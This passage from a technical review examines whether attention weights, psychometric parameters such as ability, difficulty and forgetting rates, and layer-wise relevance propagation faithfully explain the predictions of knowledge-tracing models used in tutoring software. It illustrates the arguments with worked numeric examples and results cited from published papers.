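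Liu and colleagues also tested the attention weights across many students. For each prediction, they rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1 and sorted the past exercises into low, middle and high groups. They then measured how far the student's average score in each group was from the scores to be predicted. In both models, the high group was closest and the low group furthest. They conclude that an exercise with a higher weight contributes more to the prediction.

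The test shows that students get similar scores on exercises with similar encodings, which makes the weights a sensible basis for prediction. It isn't evidence of what the model relied on, because it compares a student's scores on some exercises with her scores on others and never uses the model's prediction. If someone kept the text encoder but replaced the rest of the network with random guesses, the distances would stay the same.

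### What the weights leave out

The formula shows two reasons for caution. First, the weight depends on the text of the exercises, not on the student's answers, so exercise 4 would have had the same weight if she had got it wrong. The "because she got it right" in the explanation comes from someone looking up her answer. Second, a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a past state close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum, however similar the exercise.

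The other reason is that each past state summarises every answer up to that point. The state after exercise 4 also reflects exercises 1 to 3, and exercise 4 affects every later state. The weight on step 4 therefore does not measure the influence of exercise 4.

In the three-exercise example, suppose each new state is half the previous state plus a number for the latest answer. The states 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5 then come from a right answer that adds 0.8, a wrong one that subtracts 0.6 and a right one that adds 0.6. Because this toy network only adds and multiplies, we can trace each answer's effect through all the later states.

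| Exercise | Attention weight | State after it | Weight × state | Total effect of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| 3 (right) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sum | | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both columns add up to 0.67, but the wrong answer lowers the sum more than three times as much as its weighted state suggests. A student contesting the prediction from the weighted states would have underestimated how much that answer lowered it. The real EKT updates its states with an LSTM, which makes the effects of different answers harder to separate.

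### SAKT and AKT

Later models dropped the recurrent network and used attention throughout. Pandey and Karypis (2019), in *A Self-Attentive model for Knowledge Tracing*, introduced SAKT, which borrows its attention from the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. SAKT turns the next exercise into a vector called the query, q. It turns each past exercise, together with the student's answer and its place in the sequence, into a key k_j and a value v_j. The match between query and key sets the weight, and the weights scale the values:

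score_j = q · k_j / √d

α = softmax(score)

output = Σ_j α_j v_j

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax is the function EKT uses for its impact weights. SAKT avoids both of EKT's problems, at least in its standard form with one attention layer. Its keys contain the answers, so a weight can change when an answer does, and each value describes a single past step rather than everything before it. But a weight still doesn't show direction, so a past exercise with a weight of 0.6 may have raised or lowered the prediction.

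Pandey and Karypis first tested the weights on simulated students like those in the DKVMN experiments, with 50 exercises and five hidden concepts. They added up the weights for each pair of exercises over all students and linked each exercise to the two with the highest totals. The links sorted the exercises perfectly into the five concepts. For exercise 22, for example, SAKT put most weight on exercise 5, far back in the sequence. This is good evidence that SAKT learns which exercises belong together. That is a global explanation, and the result doesn't test the explanation of any one student's prediction.

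For individual students, the evidence is three selected examples from the 2009 ASSISTments data:

- For an exercise on scale factors, a wrong answer on dividing fractions has a weight of 0.99.
- For ordering integers, a right answer on ordering positive decimals has 0.61.
- For an exercise on rates, an earlier wrong answer on rates has 0.50.

All three are plausible, but the first has other possible explanations. Dividing fractions is the last of the four past exercises, and the weights rise steadily from first to last, so the model may simply give recent steps more weight. It is also the only one the student got wrong, which could explain its weight too. The examples don't include the model's predictions, so a reader can't tell what the weights are meant to explain.

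Another of Pandey and Karypis's experiments casts doubt on how much these weights matter. They removed the attention layer, which left a model that predicts from the most recent past exercise alone. On the 2009 data, which the published examples come from, the model did almost as well without attention, with the AUC falling only from 0.848 to 0.837. Attention mattered more on data from a 2017 ASSISTments competition, where removing it lowered the AUC from 0.734 to 0.634.

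Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan (2020), in *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing*, reran SAKT and found that it predicted worse than DKT on all four of their data sets. They suspected that a student's next answer depends mostly on the recent past, unlike a word in a sentence, which may depend on another word far away. Their own model, AKT, makes attention fade with time by multiplying each score by a decay term:

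score_j = exp(−θ · d_j) × (q · k_j / √D)

D is the length of the vectors, d_j is the distance to past step j, and θ is a decay rate that the network learns. AKT then applies softmax to the scores, as SAKT does.

AKT calculates the distance to a past exercise by multiplying the number of steps back by the share of attention, before decay, that goes to the exercises in between. If those are irrelevant, their share is small and the old exercise counts as recent. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a student who does one exercise on prime numbers, then eight on Venn diagrams, and then meets prime numbers again. Counting steps alone would penalise the earlier prime number exercise for being nine steps back, although nothing since then has been relevant.

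As a made-up example, suppose the prime number exercise has a score of 4 before decay, each Venn diagram exercise has a score of 0.5, and θ is 0.2. Without decay, the prime number exercise gets 81% of the attention. Decay based on the plain step count of 9 cuts this to 16%. AKT's adjusted distance is only about 1.8 steps, so the exercise keeps 57%.

The decay shrinks scores towards zero, so a negative score rises as an exercise gets older. With θ at 0.2, a score of −2 before decay becomes −1.6 for an exercise one step away and −0.3 for one nine steps away. A very dissimilar exercise can therefore gain weight with age, which is the opposite of forgetting. Ghosh and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for distance, which would not have this effect, but it didn't predict as well.

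AKT reintroduces both problems that SAKT avoided. It computes queries and keys from the questions alone, because Ghosh and colleagues found this much more effective than SAKT's method. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025) also describes AKT's question encoder as using no response information. A separate encoder produces the values by combining each answer with the ones before it.

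Ghosh and colleagues tested versions of the model without this mixing, which makes the weights easier to interpret. These simpler versions still compute the weights from the questions alone. On the 2009 ASSISTments data, the AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.827, a small loss that a school might accept. On the 2015 data, it fell from 0.783 to 0.733, which is much harder to accept.

The evidence that AKT's attention is interpretable consists of plots for single learners. One plot covers 20 consecutive questions and three of AKT's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, each with its own decay rate. One head spans all 20 questions, while another focuses on the last three to five. Another plot shows that when a learner who switches between two concepts returns to one of them, AKT puts weight on earlier practice of that concept rather than on more recent practice of the other.

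Ghosh and colleagues suggest that such links could help teachers choose exercises for students to repeat. But the formula computes the weights from similarity and distance, so similar and recent exercises are expected to get the most weight. The plots confirm that the mechanism works as designed, though they don't show how much the prediction would change if the student's earlier answers had been different.

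The data may also exaggerate the value of recent steps. Ghosh and colleagues' main version of the 2009 data still has the duplicate rows that Wilson and colleagues found, which reveal some answers in advance. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) found that a student's accuracy over the last ten steps separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the repeated rows, compared with 0.674 on first copies. An attention head that focuses on the last few steps may therefore be partly copying answers from duplicate rows.

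Later papers also show example plots. *Mamba4KT* (2024) includes one for a student who got questions 4 to 10 on a concept wrong and question 11 right. The model put most weight on question 11 when predicting the next answer, which the paper interprets as the model capturing a surge in mastery. One right answer after seven wrong ones could just as well be a lucky guess. BKT accounts for that possibility with its guess rate, but an attention plot doesn't show it.

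### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had the same habit of highlighting the words with the largest attention weights until Jain and Wallace (2019) tested it in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly used models that process a text in both directions with an LSTM and then apply attention to the LSTM's states. EERNN has much the same structure, with exercises in place of words, but it computes its weights by comparing exercise texts.

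Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Another is the gradient, which is how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input. They compared how these measures rank words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their data sets. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the LSTM causes the disagreement, because each of its states can contain information from every word. EKT's past states have the same weakness.

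Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They froze the rest of the model and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

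The same thing can happen in the three-exercise example. Changing the weights from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 gives a sum of 0.24 − 0.02 + 0.45, which is again 0.67. The prediction is identical, but a dashboard would now show the third exercise as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A model computes its weights for each text with a component trained alongside the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights without using that component. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false ("Existence does not Entail Exclusivity").

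This objection is strong for EKT. Its weights come from one text encoder shared by all students, so changing them for one prediction would change them for others too. To produce weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, the encoder would have to make the third exercise the most similar for every student who had done those exercises.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights couldn't differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's version. On film reviews, one such model had clearly different weights but an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.906, close to the original's 0.902.

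They then used the weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the alternative weights identified the important words just as well, they should have helped this model just as much. The table gives the F1 scores for three of the four data sets.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Film reviews | Diabetes in hospital records | Anaemia in hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
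| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Original model's attention | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Imitating model's attention | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For the film review and diabetes texts, the original weights helped and the alternative weights were far worse. For anaemia, the alternative weights did equally well. The film review and diabetes results are evidence that the original weights pick out informative words, but they don't show that the original model depended on those words. EKT's group test has the same limitation.

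The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that their results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. Later work found that whether attention explains a prediction also depends on the task and the training. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that alternative weights were harder to find after extra training on guessing hidden words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to produce them failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

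Knowledge tracing is probably one of the harder cases for using attention weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that alternative weights are especially easy to find when a model reduces many inputs to a single yes-or-no score. A knowledge tracing model does this when it turns a hundred past answers into one probability.

### Tests on knowledge tracing models

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test gave every input the same weight to see whether accuracy fell. On two sets of news articles accuracy barely fell, and they dropped those data sets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Liu and colleagues didn't include this test. They compared attention with using only the latest state. In EERNN, the two did about equally well until students had done more than 40 exercises, and attention was clearly better after about 60. But that advantage could come from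 using all the past states, whatever their weights. If equal weights did just as well, the similarity between exercises 4 and 20 would have little to do with the model's success.

Direct tests of attention weights in knowledge tracing remain very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. *AlignKT* (2025) criticises attention plots for showing which concepts are related within one sequence but not how well the student has mastered each concept. *DIKT* (2026) reports that performance drops when its own form of attention is replaced with the standard one, but this tests only accuracy. Padi and colleagues say it is contested whether attention counts as an explanation, but they test attributions for a model built on decision trees.

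*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes observing attention from changing it to see what happens, a distinction most of this work misses. Even a small intervention would be informative for the geometry student. Someone could mark exercise 4 as wrong in her record, run EKT again and see how far the prediction for exercise 20 falls, then do the same for each of her other 18 answers. If changing exercise 4 makes the largest difference, the explanation has some support; otherwise, the dashboard has highlighted the wrong exercise.

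## Building psychometric parameters into the network

Another way to explain a prediction is to split it into two numbers: how able the student is and how hard the question is. Test designers have done this since the 1950s with item response theory (IRT). Wilson and colleagues found that IRT could match or beat DKT. Some newer models combine IRT with a neural network. The network estimates quantities such as ability and difficulty from the student's history, and a fixed formula turns them into the prediction.

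### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest form of IRT, the Rasch model, gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(right) = σ(θ − β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

If a student with an ability of 0.5 meets a question with a difficulty of 1.5, her chance of answering correctly is σ(0.5 − 1.5), or 0.27. It would be 0.50 on a question with a difficulty of 0.5, and 0.73 on one with a difficulty of −0.5. A teacher can see from the ability and difficulty values that the first prediction is low because the question is too hard for this student at the moment.

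The Rasch model assumes that ability stays the same throughout a test, whereas a tutoring system is meant to change it. A network can update its estimate of ability after every answer. DKT already does something similar. In its output formula, one can regard the 200 hidden numbers as unnamed abilities and the constant added for each exercise as that exercise's easiness. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (2023) develops this view and finds that a single number for each question and skill seems to work better than DKT's long vectors.

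### Deep-IRT and QIKT

Yeung (2019), in *Deep-IRT*, added two small output layers to DKVMN, the network with a memory slot for each concept. One layer takes the vector k that represents the question and produces a difficulty. The other takes a vector f, which combines k with the relevant part of the student's memory, and produces an ability:

θ = tanh(W_θ f + b_θ)

β = tanh(W_β k + b_β)

P(right) = σ(3θ − β)

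The tanh function keeps ability and difficulty between −1 and 1. Yeung multiplies ability by 3 because the prediction could otherwise never exceed σ(2), or 0.88. As a result, equal ability and difficulty no longer mean an even chance of a correct answer. When both are 0.5, the prediction is σ(1), or 0.73, whereas a teacher who knows the Rasch model would expect 0.50.

Like DKVMN, Deep-IRT needs only tags and answers as input. On five data sets its AUC was within 0.003 of DKVMN's. One set came from a Hong Kong tablet app whose publisher had rated each question easy, medium or hard. Yeung used 131 of its questions to check the difficulty estimates. Deep-IRT's estimates correlated at 0.56 with the share of students who got a question wrong at the first attempt, and those from ordinary IRT correlated at 0.96. That share comes from the same answers the models were fitted to, so the publisher's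 ratings are the better test. The share of wrong answers correlated with those ratings at 0.40, and Deep-IRT's estimates at 0.08.

In the one student record that Yeung plotted, the student's estimated ability at solving longer equations rose after the student got one wrong, which is a familiar problem. Like Zhang and colleagues, Yeung had data on simulated students with known abilities but didn't check the estimates against those abilities.

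The formulas also don't determine how a prediction is split between ability and difficulty. Because f contains the question's vector, the "ability" can include how hard the question is. The network could set every difficulty to zero and still produce any prediction from 0.05 to 0.95 through ability alone. Tsutsumi, Guo and Ueno, in *DeepIRT with a Hypernetwork to Optimize the Degree of Forgetting*, criticise this dependence on the question and use separate networks for the student and the question. With an improved memory update, their model had an AUC of 0.816 on the 2009 ASSISTments data, compared with 0.822 for AKT, and 0.769 on the 2017 data, compared with 0.745 for AKT. They left it to future work to compare their ability estimates with those of earlier versions.

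QIKT, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Sequential Knowledge Tracing Models with Question-centric Cognitive Representations*, takes both questions and concept tags as input. It produces three scores, and the prediction is σ of their sum:

- knowledge acquisition, from an LSTM that processes past questions, their concepts and the answers;
- knowledge mastery, from a second LSTM that processes only concepts and answers;
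- knowledge application, from the second LSTM's state combined with the next question.

Scores of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.3 add up to 1.0, which gives a prediction of 0.73. A teacher might conclude that the student knows the material but will struggle to apply it to this question. The model has no separate difficulty parameter, so a low third score could result from either a hard question or a student who applies her knowledge badly.

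The training objective can also include terms that measure how well each score predicts the answer by itself. These terms make each score's level meaningful, but they conflict with adding the scores together. If each of the three scores correctly implied a 73% chance of a right answer, their sum would imply 95%. The extra terms also train all three scores on the same right and wrong answers, so only their different inputs make one "acquisition" and another "mastery".

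Replacing the IRT formula with an ordinary output layer raised QIKT's AUC by 0.001 on one data set and lowered it by 0.008 and 0.001 on the other two. To check what the scores mean, Chen and colleagues show that one student's estimated knowledge falls for a concept she keeps getting wrong and rises for one she keeps getting right.

### Named variables and a model of forgetting

IKT, the model in *Interpretable Knowledge Tracing* (Minn, Vie and colleagues, 2021), has no hidden state. It predicts performance from the skill and three named variables. Skill mastery is the estimate from BKT. The ability profile is the group of students with similar success rates in each skill to which the student belongs, updated every 20 answers. Problem difficulty is the share of students who solved the problem at the first attempt, on a ten-point scale, so a higher value means an easier problem. A dashboard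 would have to reverse this scale.

IKT combines these variables with Bayes' rule, using tables of how often each value occurs before right and wrong answers. Suppose students answer 70% of questions correctly, so the odds of a right answer are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. If high mastery is twice as common before right answers as before wrong ones, it doubles the odds. If hard problems are 0.4 times as common before right answers as before wrong ones, a hard problem multiplies the odds by 0.4. For a student with high mastery facing a hard problem, the odds are 2.33 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.87, or a probability of 0.65. The real tables also allow for links between the variables, but a teacher could still follow the calculation.

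Most of the improvement in IKT's accuracy beyond skill and mastery comes from adding problem difficulty. On the 2009 ASSISTments data, its AUC was 0.705 with skill and mastery, 0.715 with the ability profile added and 0.797 with difficulty as well. DKT, which received no information about individual problems, scored 0.721. IKT's advantage over DKT therefore comes mostly from the information about difficulty, and a network given the same information might close the gap. The comparison does not test whether the ability profile measures ability.

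Minn and colleagues also describe IKT's explanations as causal, which goes too far. The arrows in their diagram run from the answer to variables such as problem difficulty, but a wrong answer doesn't make a problem hard. An algorithm chose the links between the variables from statistical dependence in the data. *Enhanced Interpretable Knowledge Tracing for Students' Performance Prediction with Human-understandable Feature Space* (Minn and Nkambou, 2025) presents a later version that replaces the student groups with two running success rates, one for the current skill and one for problems of similar difficulty. This version predicts slightly better on average, and a student can check a rate such as "70% right on this skill so far".

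PSI-KT models learning and forgetting over time. It comes from Zhou, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive, scalable and interpretable knowledge tracing on structured domains*. The inputs are the concepts practised, the answers and the times. For each concept, the student has a knowledge value z, and her chance of a right answer is σ(z). Between exercises, z drifts towards a long-term mean μ:

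new z = r × old z + (1 − r) × μ, where r = exp(−forgetting rate × time)

If z is 2.0 after practice, μ is 0.5 and the forgetting rate is 0.1 per day, then r is about 0.50 after a week. This lowers z to 1.25 and the chance of a right answer from 0.88 to 0.78. A neural network estimates each student's forgetting rate and long-term mean, along with how erratic her knowledge is and how much she benefits from knowing prerequisites. The model also learns which concepts are prerequisites for others.

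Zhou and colleagues did much more than the others to check what their parameters mean. If the forgetting rate reflects real forgetting, a student's performance should drop more after a longer gap, and more steeply for students with higher rates. They tested this on answers the model had not yet processed. On data from Junyi Academy, a mathematics website, performance showed no clear trend with the length of the gap alone, but it did with the gap multiplied by the student's forgetting rate. This relation was statistically significant on all three of their data sets, while the internal values of the best competing model showed no significant relation on any.

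The prerequisite map did less well. The researchers ranked the candidate prerequisites for each Junyi concept and averaged one divided by the rank of the prerequisite that experts had named. PSI-KT scored 0.0086, and its best rival scored 0.0082. A random ordering of Junyi's 722 concepts would average about 0.010. PSI-KT's map may beat its rivals' on this measure, but its score gives a curriculum designer no reason to trust it.

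The table compares each model with DKT, and also with AKT where the same paper tested it. The PSI-KT rows give accuracy after training on ten answers from each of up to 1,000 students, and the other rows give AUC.

| Model | Data | Model's score | DKT | AKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-IRT | ASSISTments 2009 | 0.817 | 0.816 | – |
| Deep-IRT | College statics course | 0.831 | 0.827 | – |
| Deep-IRT | Hong Kong app | 0.687 | 0.694 | – |
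| QIKT | ASSISTments 2009 | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.785 |
| QIKT | Algebra 2005 | 0.841 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| QIKT | NeurIPS 2020 challenge | 0.804 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| IKT | ASSISTments 2009 | 0.797 | 0.721 | 0.767 |
| IKT | ASSISTments 2012 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.777 |
| IKT | Algebra 2005 | 0.851 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| PSI-KT | ASSISTments 2012 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| PSI-KT | ASSISTments 2017 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
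| PSI-KT | Junyi | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Scores from different papers aren't comparable. DKT's score on the 2009 ASSISTments data ranges from 0.721 to 0.816, depending on who prepared the data and ran the test. Within each paper, though, the models with named parameters do about as well as the opaque ones or better. PSI-KT's advantage disappears on Junyi with more than 60,000 students, where the deep models perform similarly.

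### Why a good fit does not settle the values

So a school can have named parameters and lose almost no accuracy. But accuracy may change so little because the named parameters barely restrict what the network can learn. Many different values of "ability" could then produce the same predictions.

Even the Rasch formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. A student at 0.5 facing a question at 1.5 has a 0.27 chance of answering correctly, and so does a student at 1.5 facing a question at 2.5. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the data, and here only the gaps are identifiable. Test designers fix the zero point of the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

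The convention does no harm within a single test, but a tutoring system also compares students over time. Suppose a class gets new questions every week. Adding 1 to every student's ability in week five and to the difficulty of that week's questions leaves every prediction unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers whether the class improved and got harder questions or stayed at the same level and got questions of similar difficulty. A rising ability curve on the dashboard could come entirely from the model's assumptions.

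Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling*, found a more obvious failure in a related neural model, which estimates students' mastery from a fixed set of answers. The model gives each student separate adjustable numbers that start at random. In one set of mathematics results, more than half of the comparisons between students with identical answers showed different diagnoses. A student could reasonably appeal if a classmate who gave the same answers was judged to have mastered more.

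### Recovering forgetting rates

A forgetting rate has a more specific meaning than an ability, and it should be easier to test. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, worked out when such a rate can be recovered from data. In their model, a student's mastery k of a concept lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

dk/dt = a(1 − k) − λk

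Here λ is the concept's forgetting rate. The effect of practice, a, grows as the student practises more, but with diminishing returns, and practice on one concept can also help with another. The chance of a right answer depends on k, on the topic's difficulty and on one other parameter for the topic.

They proved that, for two concepts, a suitable practice schedule determines every parameter. The schedule must include a period of rest, when a is zero and only forgetting remains. If mastery falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in ten days without practice, λ is ln(0.8/0.6)/10, or 0.029 per day. The student must also practise each concept alone, at more than one intensity. The change in mastery of the other concept shows how much practice transfers. Varying the intensity distinguishes a concept that responds strongly to light practice from one that responds weakly to heavy practice.

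On simulated data that met these conditions, the formulas recovered the parameters to within rounding error. Kostanian and Beklaryan have no proof for five concepts, but training still recovered the prerequisite links exactly. The proof assumes that someone can observe mastery directly, continuously and without error. When they added errors of 0.01 to the mastery values, the recovered parameters were off by 18%. With errors of 0.05, the parameters were off by a factor of more than 30.

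They then fitted the model to the records of Junyi students, using a sample of 25,000 students and 39 topics. The forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty, measured as the share of wrong answers, and the result was nearly the same in five training runs. Many papers would present this as evidence that the rates are meaningful. Several checks suggest otherwise:

- After they shuffled the order of each student's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting, the correlation was still 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the same run in the original order.
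- The slip rates from plain BKT, which has no forgetting, correlated with difficulty at 0.80.
- The rates correlated at 0.49 with a direct measure of forgetting when the model used real dates and times, and at 0.50 when it didn't.
- A version with one forgetting rate for all 39 topics predicted equally well, with an AUC of 0.655.

The most persuasive check kept the real practice schedule but replaced the answers with simulated ones, in which every topic had the same forgetting rate. The fitted rates should have been equal, but they ranged from 0.030 to 0.085, almost exactly as on the real data, and correlated with difficulty at 0.72. The remaining difference between 0.72 and 0.83 is unexplained.

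The equation shows why a difficult topic can look like one that students forget quickly. Under steady practice, mastery settles at a/(a + λ), where λ is the forgetting rate. If a is 0.10, mastery settles at 0.67 when λ is 0.05 and at 0.50 when λ is 0.10. The model can therefore fit poor answers on a topic by raising either the topic's forgetting rate or its difficulty.

Only long gaps between exercises could show whether a student forgets slowly or quickly, and the Junyi records contain few. About 97% of the gaps were shorter than an hour. In PSI-KT's formula, a student with a forgetting rate of 0.1 per day retains 99.9% of the distance from her long-term mean after ten minutes, and one with a rate of 0.3 retains 99.8%. After a week the figures are 50% and 12%. The students did forget, as accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after more than thirty days. But only 2.4%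 of the answers followed a gap of a day or more, too few to influence the fit much.

A tutor that schedules extra revision for topics with high fitted forgetting rates may therefore just be scheduling it for hard topics, even for students who never understood the topic and need teaching instead. The model in these experiments also counted time in exercises rather than days, so its rates couldn't have set a revision date. The findings come from one model, which predicts worse than DKT, and they don't prove that PSI-KT's rates are wrong. PSI-KT's test on later answers is also stronger evidence than a correlation with difficulty. That test would be more convincing if the relation disappeared after someone shuffled the students' answers and refitted the model.

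The 2025 review also needs correcting where it says that different BKT parameters can yield identical predictions. As Kostanian and Beklaryan explain, Doroudi and Brunskill proved that students' answers do determine the parameters under mild conditions. They also found that the best-fitting values can contradict the parameters' names, so a uniquely determined "guess rate" can still describe something other than guessing.

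### Constraints, anchors and designed practice

Constraints can rule out some of the alternatives. Li and colleagues compute each diagnosis directly from the student's answers, so identical answers always get the same diagnosis, and they require that a right answer never lowers it. This makes a single trained model consistent, though retraining could still produce a different scale. A developer can also report one shared forgetting rate if it predicts as well as 39 separate ones. This gives the teacher less detail, but only detail that the data didn't support.

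Anchoring fixes the scale using something outside the model. If a few of the same questions appear in weeks one and five, and their difficulty hasn't changed, the class's results on them show whether it improved. Two classes that otherwise practise different material can also share questions, to put their results on the same scale. But the anchor questions must stay unfamiliar, or students may improve on them just by remembering the answers.

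Estimating forgetting rates requires different data. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend data that include real breaks from practice, and periods of work on a single concept in which the intensity varies at least twofold. A school could collect some of this data by randomly choosing whether to return to a topic after a day, a week or a month, and setting comparable questions each time.

Even designed practice may give only rough estimates of forgetting when the system records only whether answers are right or wrong. Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 students on such a schedule. With their first settings, the answers contained almost no information about forgetting, and the model recovered nothing. They then chose settings that made forgetting easier to detect. The fitted rates now correlated at 0.40 with the true ones after allowing for difficulty, and this fell to 0.03 when they shuffled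 the answers. But the model estimated true rates between 0.01 and 0.2 as between 0.044 and 0.073, so it greatly understated how much topics differed. Estimates like these might help a teacher decide which topics to revise first, but not how long to wait before revising them.

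## Attributing a prediction to past answers after training

Psychometric parameters help only if the developer built the model around them. A school whose tutoring software runs on an ordinary DKT network can't add parameters for ability or forgetting rate afterwards, but it can run a separate procedure on the trained network to give each past answer an attribution. An attribution is a signed score for how much that answer raised or lowered the prediction.

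### Passing the prediction backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the predicted probability back through the network one layer at a time, until each past answer is assigned a share of it. Lu, Wang and colleagues applied it to DKT in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2020).

Each unit in the network multiplies every input a_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and adds a constant b. Call the total a. If the unit has relevance R to pass back, input i receives

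R_i = R × w_i a_i / (a ± ε)

Here ε is a tiny number, with the same sign as a, that prevents division by zero. If an input feeds several units, its total is the sum of what it receives from each of them.

Suppose a unit has two weighted inputs, 0.9 and −0.3, no constant, and a relevance of 0.8 to pass back. The total is 0.6, so the first input receives 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.2 and the second receives −0.4, which add up to the original 0.8. If the unit also has a constant of −0.2, the total falls to 0.4 and the shares become 1.8 and −0.6, which add up to 1.2. Lu and colleagues count the constant in the denominator but give it no share, so the total relevance can grow or shrink as it is passed back.

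DKT's LSTM units also contain gates, which multiply a value by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of it is kept. Lu and colleagues assign all the relevance to the value and none to the gate. If a wrong answer closes a gate halfway, it lowers the prediction by erasing half of what the network had stored from earlier right answers, but it receives no relevance for that effect.

Their worked example is a student with seven past answers. The network gives her a 0.746 chance of getting the next subtraction question right.

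| Past question | Concept | Answer | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addition | Right | 0.15 |
| 2 | Addition | Right | 0.17 |
| 3 | Area of a rectangle | Wrong | −0.05 |
| 4 | Area of a rectangle | Right | 0.09 |
| 5 | Subtraction | Wrong | −0.20 |
| 6 | Subtraction | Right | 0.50 |
| 7 | Subtraction | Right | 0.58 |

The scores look sensible in that the subtraction answers count most, addition counts a little and geometry hardly at all. But they add up to 1.24, well above the prediction they are supposed to divide up, probably because of the constants. A teacher therefore shouldn't take 0.58 to mean that question 7 added 58 percentage points.

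Lu and colleagues then checked the method on 48,673 histories of 15 answers from the 2009 ASSISTments data. Using the first 14 answers, the network predicted the last one correctly in 34,311 cases. In most of these cases, the method gave at least 90% of the past answers the expected sign, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones.

That check provides little information about the network, because a procedure that didn't use the network and gave +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one would score 100%. A faithful procedure might score lower, since Yeung and Yeung found that DKT's prediction for an exercise often falls after a student answers it correctly. The other check does use the network. Lu and colleagues deleted the answers that LRP scored as most important and ran the network again. More of its correct predictions became wrong, and more of its wrong predictions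 became correct, than after random deletions.

They also averaged the scores over many students to map which concepts are relevant to which, and the map shows rough clusters for algebra, geometry and statistics. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the longer journal version, evaluates the method on pairs of skills and answers and reports that the scores capture differences and relationships between skills.

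### Larger data and longer histories

The same team repeated the work twice on EdNet, a dataset from a Korean tutoring service with more than 780,000 users. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Knowledge Tracing Model on EdNet Dataset*, judged the results similar to those on ASSISTments. About 70% of histories had the expected sign on at least 90% of their answers when the network predicted a right answer, compared with about 56% when it predicted a wrong one.

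Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Large Dataset Matter?*, trained new networks on both data sets. Nearly 80% of the ASSISTments histories reached the 90% mark, but only about half of the EdNet histories did. The EdNet figure had been nearly 70% in the previous paper, which used the same method on an earlier network.

LRP also did worse on longer histories. The share of answers whose scores had the expected sign was most often above 90% in histories of 15 or 50 answers, but 80% to 90% in histories of 100 or 200. Deleting the top-scored answers also changed fewer predictions when histories were longer, and the team concludes that LRP has more trouble finding the important answers in a long history.

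The deletion result also has a simpler explanation. Removing five answers takes away more than a third of a 14-answer history but only 2.5% of a 199-answer one, so deletion would have less effect on the longer history even if the ranking were perfect. The comparison between data sets has a similar problem. On EdNet the network predicted a right answer for 93% of the 15-answer histories, and predictions that lopsided may be hard to reverse. The team suggests that EdNet's larger number of learners might explain the difference, but it didn't test this by training on a smaller sample of EdNet.

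This weakness matters whatever its cause, because real students' records are often long. A student with 200 answers needs much more help finding the ones that influenced the prediction than a student with 14, who could read them all.

### A rule shared by five networks

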